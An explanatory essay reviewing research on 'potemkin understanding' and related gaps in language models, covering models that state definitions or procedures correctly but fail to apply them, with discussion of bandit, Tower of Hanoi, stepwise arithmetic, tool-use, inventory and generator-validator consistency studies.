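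In symbols, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each text it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people can have. A keystone S is a minimal subset of X for which this holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

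A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f passes the keystone but is still wrong somewhere:

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

Each x on which the two interpretations differ is a potemkin. Exams made for people are valid for models if models have no possible interpretations that people lack. Otherwise, a model that scores 95% on one sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam, but we can't infer that it has the other abilities of a person with that score.

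The definition is strict, because a single error makes f differ from f\*. Someone who knows the haiku rule but miscounts the syllables of one poem would also have potemkin understanding, unless we treat the miscount as a slip in performance rather than a lack of competence. To make that allowance for people but not for models, we would need a way to tell a model's slips from its misunderstandings, and the definition doesn't include one.

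### Three ways to use a concept

The experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The models first had to define a concept correctly and then use it in three kinds of task.

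In the classification task, a model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. Each literary technique and each game-theory concept had five true and five false examples. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, and PhD students in economics wrote the game-theory examples. The examples for the biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists checked each post for two biases, and the majority view served as the correct answer.

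In the generation task, a model had to produce an example of the concept that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that the result fit the concept or no longer fit it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The researchers graded the definitions and the literary responses, computer programs graded the game theory responses, and psychologists graded the responses about biases.

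### What a potemkin rate of 0.55 means

The models defined the concepts correctly in 94.2% of cases, or about 211 of 224. The potemkin rate is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score half, the researchers double this share, so that a model that only guesses has a rate of 1:

potemkin rate = 2 × share of wrong answers

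The overall rate for classification was 0.55, which is double the share of wrong answers (about 27.5%). A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would get this rate, because half of its guesses would be wrong. The rates for generation and editing were both 0.40, and the researchers didn't double these, so 40% of the responses were wrong. Classification therefore had the smallest share of errors, even though its published rate was the highest.

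This has confused at least one reader. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling inflates the results, so it halves all the rates to recover the true error rates. Halving is right for classification but wrong for generation and editing, where it turns the 40% into 20%. The version of the paper in the conference proceedings is also confusing, because it gives an overall classification rate of 0.44, although the seven models' rates in its table are all at least 0.47 and average 0.55.

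Averaging the models' results by subject, and undoing the doubling for classification, gives these shares of wrong responses:

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at recognising biases but best at making up examples of them, and in game theory it was the other way round. A general inability to apply definitions wouldn't produce this pattern, so much of the failure must depend on the particular tasks.

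The game-theory generation tasks were hard. In one, a model had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs that were all different and produced a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Someone who knows what Pareto optimality is may still need paper and several attempts to build such a table. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory.

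One condition in the paper's list is impossible to meet if taken literally. It requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, even across the two players. But in a symmetric game, both players can receive the same set of payoffs, so every payoff appears at least twice. This affects only one of the nine game-theory concepts, and the grading program may have applied a looser version of the condition.

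The high error rate for recognising biases may be partly due to ambiguous examples. In one post, a man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Sensible readers could disagree, and a model that disagreed with the majority would get a higher potemkin rate.

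### Models as judges of their own examples

A model could get these tasks wrong because it consistently uses one mistaken version of the concept, like a person who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or because it uses several conflicting versions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model what it had written and asked whether it was an example of the concept. A model is inconsistent if it gives "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and then answers that they aren't one.

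The average incoherence score was 0.22. This score is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%, while the other seven models averaged under 6%. The researchers conclude that the failures come from incoherence as well as mistaken ideas.

They also built an automated procedure that needs no human graders. It starts with a question from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If a model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error added. The same model then grades both versions in new queries. Rejecting the original answer or accepting the altered one counts as a failure. The overall rate was 0.62, which corresponds to failures in 31% of cases.

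In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly identifies two people as second cousins. It then writes a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answers that they are third cousins, and marks this answer wrong. The mistake was in the grading, since third cousins share great-great-grandparents.

The researchers regard the result as a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the verdict must be wrong, and if it accepts a wrong answer of its own, the procedure misses the error. But the grading instructions told models to accept an answer only if its reasoning was also completely correct, so a strict grader might reject a correct answer because of a small flaw in the explanation. A model might also fail to make its altered answer wrong, or overlook the error when grading even though it understands the concept.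 Even if the argument is right, the lower bound is 31% rather than the doubled figure, which isn't a share of anything the researchers counted.

For four of the models, the undoubled results look like this:

| | Wrong classifications | Contradicted own examples | Failed automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 2% | 25% |
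| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 5% | 43% |

The models made about the same number of classification errors, but two of them often contradicted themselves and two hardly ever did. So incoherence, at least as this test measures it, can't be the main reason for the classification errors. DeepSeek-R1 may have had mistaken but consistent ideas, or disagreed with the experts about unclear cases. The test can't rule out incoherence on harder material, because the models could choose obvious examples.

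Models that reason before answering contradict themselves less but do no better on the automated test, a puzzle raised in the LessWrong post. The most likely explanation is that a consistent model can easily tell an obvious haiku from an obvious non-haiku, while the automated test requires it to spot errors that were designed to be subtle. A model that approved every answer would fail that test half the time and get a potemkin rate of 1, however well it understood the concepts. Other researchers call disagreement between a model's answers and its judgments of them the generator-validator gap, and have measured it on many other kinds of task.

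### People who can define a concept but not use it

The argument about keystones assumes that anyone who can define a concept correctly can also use it. The LessWrong post calls this obviously wrong, since students memorise definitions to pass exams, and others can give examples of a concept they couldn't define. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. Instead, they point to selected errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make.

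Experts can fail to apply basic concepts from their own field. In *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, Ferraro and Taylor (2005) gave 199 professional economists a question adapted from an introductory textbook. The economists had to imagine that they had won a free ticket to see Eric Clapton, which they couldn't resell. Their next-best option was to see Bob Dylan, whose tickets cost $40 and whom they would pay up to $50 to see. They then chose the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton from four options: $0, $10, $40 or $50. The textbook answer is $10, because they would give up an evening worth $50 to them but save the $40 ticket price. Only 21.6% of the economists chose it, less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

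The study didn't ask the economists to define opportunity cost first, so it doesn't give a potemkin rate for people. Potter and Sanders (2012) also dispute its grading in a reply, arguing that the other answers are defensible under different ways of accounting for the cost. The same objection could apply to some of the models' "wrong" answers about biases.

*Surprises from mathematics education research* describes the same problem in students, who often rely on their mental picture of a concept and don't switch readily to its formal definition. A student may recite that a circle is the set of points at an equal distance from a centre, yet refuse to call a diamond a circle when distance means the number of blocks walked along a city grid.

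All this undermines the claim that a correct definition proves understanding in people, but it doesn't show that people fail as often as these models did. Most people who had just explained the ABAB rhyme scheme probably wouldn't complete the poem with "soft", and even the LessWrong post's author expects people to do better than the models. But without results from people on the same tasks, nobody can say how much of the 27.5% or the 40% is specific to models.

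### Whether a definition is the easier question

Much of the benchmark in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* is harder than the definition questions that models pass. The paper's summary for general readers calls the tasks they fail "simpler", which is plausible for the poem. But while a model can reproduce a standard definition from its training, using the concept takes other skills, such as counting syllables, working out a player's best strategy or interpreting a stranger's motives.

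Another of the paper's examples shows that applying a definition can take more steps than stating it. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but it gave a wrong answer when asked for a possible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2. To answer correctly, it had to work out from two separate comparisons that the side must be longer than 5 and shorter than 9. The prompt asked for only a number, so the model couldn't write out these steps. This may have made the task harder, though DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that reasoning in writing doesn't remove the problem.

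The models got 94.2% of the definitions right, so the potemkin rate leaves out only the 13 or so combinations of model and concept where the definition was wrong. This makes it almost the same as the ordinary error rate on the tasks. To test whether a correct definition predicts correct use, we would need to compare the error rates after correct and wrong definitions, and 13 cases are too few for that.

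The paper also tested a more demanding keystone, which required a correct definition plus up to four correct classifications. It then checked whether the model got ten more classifications right. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with a definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, which the paper calls a modest gain. But passing is hard, since a model that was right 85% of the time, independently on each question, would get all ten right only about 20% of the time. The pass rate doubled when the model had also classified four examples correctly, so those classifications were much better evidence of understanding than the definition alone.

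### An empty facade or an overruled ability

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, object to calling the ABAB case a potemkin. A potemkin village has nothing behind its facade, but GPT-4o could both explain the scheme and recognise that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft". They argue that a model contains many mechanisms working in parallel, and that those it uses to explain a concept may be separate from those it uses to apply it. These abilities usually go together in people, so a teacher can reasonably take a good explanation as a sign of competence. In models, one ability is much weaker evidence of another.

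A wrong answer also doesn't show what went wrong inside the network. The mechanism for finding a rhyme might be missing, or it might be present but inactive, wrongly applied or overridden by another mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment by Rai and colleagues on closing brackets, in which strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised some models' accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Those models already had the ability, but less reliable mechanisms were masking it.

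If something similar happened in the poem, strengthening GPT-4o's internal representation of the sound of "out" should make it write a word that rhymes with "out". Researchers outside OpenAI can't test this on GPT-4o, but they could on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with similar potemkin rates.

### Results since June 2025

The potemkin rates were published in June 2025 and cover models released in 2024 and early 2025. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rate for a newer model, repeated the experiment or given the tasks to people. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger in general.

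The closest thing to a later measurement is PotARCin's figure of about 8% for answers that contradicted a model's own correct program. The tasks are too different for a comparison with the 27.5% to show progress, but the result shows that the problem still existed in 2026.

Newer models also have trouble judging their own work. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models work with invented laws of physics, such as force equalling mass times velocity. The models failed to notice their own mistake in 22 of the 30 trials that contained one. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that models lose track of constraints during long calculations even when they can state those constraints correctly.

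*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measured a similar gap in reasoning about other people's minds. A model might correctly state that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, but then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On SimpleToM, a benchmark of such stories, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower when they had to apply this knowledge to someone's behaviour than when they only had to state it. Extra help in the prompt recovered part of the difference, and so did further training. The improvement from prompting is better evidence that a model already had the ability, since further training could have taught it something new.

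## Correct procedures that models fail to carry out

A procedure leaves less to work out than a definition does, because it gives every step. A writer who knows what a haiku is, for example, still has to find words that fit the syllable pattern. If a model states a correct procedure and still gets the task wrong, it may have made small errors that accumulated over many steps, made its choice in some other way, or lacked information that the procedure requires.

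### A rule for choosing between slot machines

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (April 2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested Google's open-weight Gemma2 models on a classic gambling problem. A player has 50 presses to win as much as possible from several buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing the best button found so far brings in money now, while trying another may reveal a better one.

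The upper-confidence-bound rule handles this by giving each button a score and choosing the highest:

score = average payout so far + √(2 × ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of presses of that button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten presses, red has averaged 0.6 over eight presses and blue 0.4 over two. Red scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36 and blue scores 0.4 + 1.52 = 1.92, so under the rule the player presses blue next despite its lower average. An untried button has n = 0 and counts as having an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

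Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to write down this rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted its working as correct if it gave the highest score to the button that the rule actually scores highest. By this standard, 87% of the working was correct (89% according to the appendix). But after correct working, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the introduction), it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The researchers call a model's failure to act on its knowledge a "knowing-doing gap".

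In one response, the model had tried only blue and green in 11 presses. It scored them 1.17 and 1.47, gave the untried buttons infinite scores, wrote that it would explore those later, and pressed green. It also miscalculated blue's score, which should have been about 1.58 by the formula it wrote, but this made no difference to the choice. The model had all the information it needed and only had to pick a button with an infinite score.

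The failure is narrower than the percentages suggest, because the model can make the 58% error only while it has an untried button left. Once it has tried them all, the best-scoring button it has tried is also the best overall, and the researchers count pressing it as correct. In another test, the researchers had the models try every button once at the start, and Gemma2 27B then played almost as well as the rule. It could evidently choose well between buttons it had tried but put off trying new ones. One could also argue that a model that plans to explore infinite scores "later" hasn't fully understood the rule, and the grading of its working wouldn't detect this.

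Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the payouts they received. Both then earned closer to what perfect play would have earned. When there were ten buttons, the share that the smallest model tried also rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they don't report repeating the test in which a model writes the rule and then acts, so the results don't show how much more closely a trained model follows a rule it has stated.

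### Tower of Hanoi and its critics

The slot-machine rule takes a few lines to carry out, but other procedures are very long even though each step is simple. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models one such procedure in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

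The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason in writing before answering. They solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero as the number of disks grew. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) puts the sharp decline at around eight disks. When Shojaee and colleagues included the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same sizes. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have trouble with exact computation, because following an algorithm should be easier than finding one.

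Supplying the algorithm would help little if the models already knew it, which is likely for such a famous puzzle. The result therefore counts against a missing method as the cause. It doesn't show that the models were reasoning badly at each step, because even rare slips ruin a long solution. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it gets m moves right with probability pᵐ:

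| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets 99% of single moves right would thus appear to collapse at about the puzzle size where these models did. But a constant error rate per move doesn't explain why, near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of room to write more.

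In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argues that models were cutting their answers short. He cites a replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write. This may explain some failures, but we can't tell how many from one such remark.

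His objection to the scoring of River Crossing is stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but the models got zero for failing to find one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. These scores should be discarded, though that doesn't affect the results for the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. Shojaee and colleagues also report failures on a puzzle about swapping coloured checkers, where the solution lengthens much more slowly as pieces are added. Swapping twenty checkers takes 120 moves, fewer than a Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

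Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program in Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm figures. He infers that the models understood the algorithm and that the original test did not separate reasoning from typing out the moves. The programs show that a model can give a correct method precisely enough for a computer to run, but because the computer makes the 32,767 moves, it remains unclear whether the model could make them itself. A model might also have remembered the program, which appears in many programming textbooks.

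### Arithmetic with 5 to 95 steps

The Tower of Hanoi makes it hard to separate slips from answers cut short, because the main score only records whether the whole solution worked. In May 2026, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used procedures where they could check every intermediate result. A procedure starts with two numbers, x and y, and each step combines two earlier values. With x = 6 and y = 2, it might go like this:

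- S₃ = x + y = 8
- S₄ = S₃ − y = 6
- S₅ = S₄ ÷ y = 3
- S₆ = S₅ × S₃ = 24
- S₇ = S₆ − S₄ = 18

The model gets the whole procedure and has to return the final value. Average accuracy across 15 open-weight models fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

The researchers also measured exact execution, which is how often an answer contained exactly the required number of visible steps. Between 5 and 95 steps, this rate fell by 57.0 percentage points in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and by only 2.7 in OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b. Both models lost more than 55 points of accuracy, so the gap in exact execution is a poor measure of the difference in their ability to follow instructions. gpt-oss-120b often gave an answer without writing the steps at all, so its exact execution rate had little to do with how well it calculated. Even among answers with the right number of steps,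 only 36.9% had every step correct.

Ten models usually showed their working, which allows a better measure. Panda and colleagues checked each step against the model's own earlier values, so one mistake didn't make every later step count as wrong. On average, the models completed 88.8% of the steps before their first error in 5-step procedures and 28.4% in 95-step procedures.

Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every length. But as the procedures got longer, the share of first errors that came from using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. Accuracy also fell when steps used values from further back. So the models were failing to keep track of values and steps as well as miscalculating. Seven of the models reached the right answer despite an error in the working on 12 to 20% of all problems, which can happen if no later step uses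 the incorrect result.

With a constant error rate per step, accuracy would have fallen much more steeply. Accuracy of 63% on 5-step procedures corresponds to about 91% per step, and at that rate almost no 95-step answer would be correct. However, the average combines very different cases. Addition and subtraction scored about 35 points higher than multiplication and division, and two models did badly at every length. Missing or unreadable answers, rather than calculation errors, accounted for 28.8% of wrong answers at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95.

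Panda and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, and the Tower of Hanoi results are from models released by early 2025. By late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Those tasks also require many steps, but a model that can run its code and read the error messages has a chance to correct its mistakes. The older failures are therefore poor evidence of how long a task current models can complete.

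### Does the architecture prevent execution?

In July 2025, Zhang proposed a more general explanation, which he calls "computational split-brain syndrome". He compares the models to neurological patients who can describe an action but not perform it. He makes three claims about why models like those that compared 9.11 and 9.9 incorrectly can explain a procedure but not follow it.

A model learns what "9.11" means from every context in which it appears, including dates and software versions. Zhang argues that the resulting associations keep the model from treating 9.11 purely as a quantity. When he asked Llama 2 7B to continue "9.11 is a", it produced words such as "day" and "tragedy", whereas "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal".

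Zhang also claims that the network can't calculate exactly. Attention layers can gather the numbers and the operation but can't produce a new result, so the feed-forward (MLP) layers must produce it. He argues that these layers can only approximate multiplication, so training fills them with memorised patterns instead of a general method.

The remaining claim is that next-token training teaches a model to reproduce "to multiply, first split one number into parts" and "56 × 76 = 4256" as separate pieces of text, without making the first control how it produces the second. To test this, Zhang compared Llama 2's representations of 250 arithmetic problems, each written as an instruction, an equation and a sentence stating the result. The instructions formed a separate group from the other two. But equations and result sentences both state an answer, while an instruction describes a method, so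 we would expect the model to represent them differently even if the claim were false. The separation also doesn't show that the representation of an instruction can't influence that of an equation. Intervening on the instruction's representation would be a better test.

The claim about exact calculation is too strong. Zhang supports it by placing multiplication outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, but multiplying two whole numbers belongs to this class. To choose the right token, a network also needs only an approximation close enough to rule out the wrong ones. Training may still fail to find a reliable solution, but the architecture doesn't make one impossible for numbers of limited length.

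The slot-machine experiment fits his claim about training much better than the other two do, because Gemma2 had already computed the scores, and choosing an infinite one requires no multiplication. But the experiment also provides evidence against the claim. Schmied and colleagues used ordinary next-token training to fine-tune a Gemma2 model on 32,000 games played according to the upper-confidence-bound rule. The model then played about as well as the rule, whether or not the examples included written calculations. So this kind of training can teach a model to carry out at least a simple procedure if the data show it in use.

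Zhang regards written reasoning and the use of code as workarounds that leave the underlying limits in place. This is reasonable for code, because another system executes it. But written reasoning comes from the same network, trained on the same objective, and in some experiments, such as those on written carries in addition, models do use what they write. If writing out the steps can enable a model to carry out a procedure correctly, the gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out isn't a fixed property of the architecture. Excluding written steps as a workaround would limit the theory to answers given in one pass, so it couldn't explain why Gemma2 failed to use scores it had written down.

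### Knowing which tools to use

Comparing versions of one model can also test whether a failure comes from the architecture, because an architectural limit should affect them all. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether models use external tools when they need them. For example, a model needs a tool to find today's weather in Paris but not to name the capital of France. The researchers first asked each model to list the tools a task required, without using any, then gave it the task and recorded which tools it used.

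On tasks that required tools, the non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B listed the right tools but used the wrong ones 43.87% of the time. It listed the wrong tools but used the right ones only 1.29% of the time, a difference of 42.58 percentage points. For the thinking version, which reasons in writing first, the corresponding figures were 4.31% and 2.35%, a difference of only 1.96 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models turn correct judgements into action. The results on tasks that required no tools suggest something less impressive:

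| Share of tasks right | Non-thinking Qwen3-235B | Thinking Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Tools needed: listed correctly | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Tools needed: used correctly | 54.5% | 94.5% |
| No tools needed: judged correctly | 8.0% | 24.6% |
| No tools needed: used none | 45.2% | 18.3% |

The non-thinking version listed tools for 92% of the tasks that needed none. Its near-perfect lists for the other tasks may therefore reflect a habit of listing the available tools rather than knowledge of when it needs them. The thinking version used tools more often, both when they were needed and when they weren't, which must be part of why the gap closed. The two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

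Reasoning did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons in writing, but its excess was 44.51 points on the tasks that required tools. On mixed tasks, where a model needed tools for only some parts, GPT-5 had an excess of 72.55 points. It listed the right tools for 82% of these tasks but used exactly the right ones for 9%. Many other models had a smaller excess only because they got both the list and the action wrong, so an excess near zero isn't a sign of competence. The variation in excess is hard to reconcile with a single architectural limit.

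### Separating missing information from failure to act

A model may make a bad decision in a changing situation because it failed to identify what was happening. Comparing the model with a reference that has access to hidden facts can't show whether this was the cause, because the reference would do better even if the model made perfect use of the information it had. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, July 2026) uses a reference that receives the same information as the model.

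The model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden factors, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affect the importer's costs. Each week the model receives a report with unreliable signs of these problems, such as waiting times for ships, then places an order and writes down its reasons. Another language model notes which problems those reasons mention, without being told which are real.

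The reference program uses the same reports to calculate how likely each problem is. It simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest from a short list of actions. At the other extreme, a simple rule restores stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the warning signs. A model's skill is its position between the two:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

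In one simulation, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude therefore saved $562 of the $2,169 that the reference saved over the simple rule, which gives it a skill of 0.26. If the reports contain no sign of a problem, the problem affects the reference too, so the model isn't at a disadvantage. If the reports do contain signs and the model misses them, its written reasons should show this. A model that names the problem but still has a much higher cost than the reference has failed at some step after recognizing the problem.

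All four models that Deb and Krishnan tested detected 84 to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Their average skill varied far more:

| Model | Average skill |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 |

The two models with negative scores did worse on average than a rule of ignoring every warning, although they detected problems slightly faster than the other models.

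Models could go wrong by doing too little or too much. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested but declined to order more because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were held up by the congestion, and the model ended up with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by paying for air freight, fixing its shipping rates for four weeks and ordering 80 units when it already had 117 in transit. The extra costs continued after the canal reopened.

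Deb and Krishnan also report how often a model ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 34%, compared with 19% in weeks when it missed the problem. The rate is higher when the model notices the problem because serious problems are both easier to notice and more likely to empty the shelves, so it is a poor measure of failure to act.

The models still have less information than the reference program, which has the exact probabilities that govern each problem, while they get only a description in words. A model might know that the port is congested without knowing how long congestion usually lasts, and so order too little. Claude had also written only a diagnosis of the problem, whereas Gemma2 had written a rule that picked out a particular button. A stricter test would ask a model to state its ordering rule in advance, then run that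 rule as a program on the same 26 weeks and compare its costs with the model's own. If the program did better, the model would have failed to follow a good rule, but if it did equally badly, the rule itself would be at fault.

A model's written reasons may also leave out information it has. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had open-weight models play games against opponents whose strategies or cards they couldn't see. Probes usually recovered these hidden facts from the models' internal activity more accurately than the models could state them. The best action given the probes' estimates would have earned more than the models' own choices in about 95% of games. The researchers trained the probes on the true answers, so this doesn't prove that the models could have used the information. When the researchers put the probes' estimates in the prompt,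 the models' actions followed those estimates more closely than when the information was only internal, but the models didn't consistently win more.

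## Models that reject their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this exchange to introduce the generator-validator gap, the disagreement between a model's answers and its judgments of whether they are correct. The generator and the validator are the same model given different prompts.

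A true-or-false verdict doesn't describe a method, so it can't be a faithful or unfaithful account of how the model added. The gap is still relevant because both prompts test the same knowledge but get conflicting results. Asking for a method also tests that knowledge, and it differs from asking for the answer much more than a true-or-false question does. In the potemkin experiments, models likewise rejected some of their own examples of a concept.

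### Recognising an answer and producing one

Some gap between recognising a right answer and producing it is normal, because recognising it is easier. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease". The models learned to confirm the cure before they could name it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to confirm it declined more slowly.

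The researchers then replaced the cure in the training text with a different one. The models stopped naming the old cure but kept confirming it, and they confirmed the new one too. The training text did not include any statement that the old cure was wrong.

Recent commercial models also judge answers better than they produce them. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, so its judgments were right 84% of the time on average. Allowing for lucky guesses, as the potemkin rate does, lowers that average to 68%, so the gap is closer to 18 points than 34. Giving the model more time to reason didn't close the gap.

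A model that confirms both cures will confirm whichever one it names, so researchers who show it only its own answers will find no gap between the answers it gives and the answers it accepts.

### Why always answering yes has to fail

To measure the gap, Li and colleagues start with a generator query, such as "What is 89541 - 9374?" They then put the model's answer, 80167, into a validator query that asks whether the computation is correct. Scoring the model by the share of its own answers that it accepts would be misleading, because a validator that always answers "True" would get 100%.

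The repair is to make the right verdict unpredictable. In some tasks, the researchers ask the generator for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, at random. The pair counts as consistent if the verdict matches the request:

consistent if r = v

Here r is 1 for prompts to give a correct answer and −1 for prompts to give a wrong one, and v is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". In other tasks, the validator chooses between two texts, labelled A and B in random order. A validator that always gives the same reply scores about 50%.

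The repaired score can count a pair as inconsistent even when the validator's verdict is right. For example, a model asked for a wrong answer to 7 + 8 might write 15, which the validator then correctly accepts. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from models failing to write wrong answers when asked.

The six tasks were:

- adding and subtracting numbers of up to five digits
- "plan arithmetic", where the model changes one number in an equation to reach a new total, for example turning 9 × 19 + 9 × 9 = 252 into 9 × 11 + 9 × 9 = 180
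- trivia questions
- rewriting a sentence in a given style
- giving harmless replies to harmful questions
- staying in character when the task conflicts with the character, such as a gun-control advocate who has to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment

In June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. GPT-4's consistency was 95.3% on trivia but only 52.0% on staying in character, which is close to chance. In the published version of the paper, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) note that models tend to be more consistent on tasks where they are more accurate. A low score may thus reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the model's tendency to answer differently when asked in two ways.

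### Training on the pairs that agree

Li and colleagues then tried to make the model more consistent without using any known correct answers. They collected Alpaca-30B's answers and verdicts, discarded the inconsistent pairs, and fine-tuned the model on both the answers and the verdicts in the remaining pairs. The fine-tuned model then produced the pairs for the next round. After three rounds, average consistency had risen from 65.1% to 94.1%. (The starting figure is higher than 59.9% because the model now reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks.) The gain depended on the filtering, since fine-tuning on all the pairs, consistent or not, left consistency at 63.4%.

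The reasoning behind the method is that an answer is more likely to be right if the validator agrees with it. On trivia, the generator was indeed right about 10 percentage points more often in the consistent pairs. But the effects on accuracy varied widely between tasks:

| Before → after three rounds (%) | Consistent | Answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9 → 96.5 | 66.8 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 82.9 |
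| Plan arithmetic | 71.2 → 97.0 | 44.1 → 47.5 | 97.0 → 96.3 |
| Staying in character | 49.0 → 98.0 | 41.8 → 83.7 | 81.7 → 99.6 |
| Trivia | 79.9 → 96.4 | 66.3 → 67.5 | 65.4 → 69.6 |
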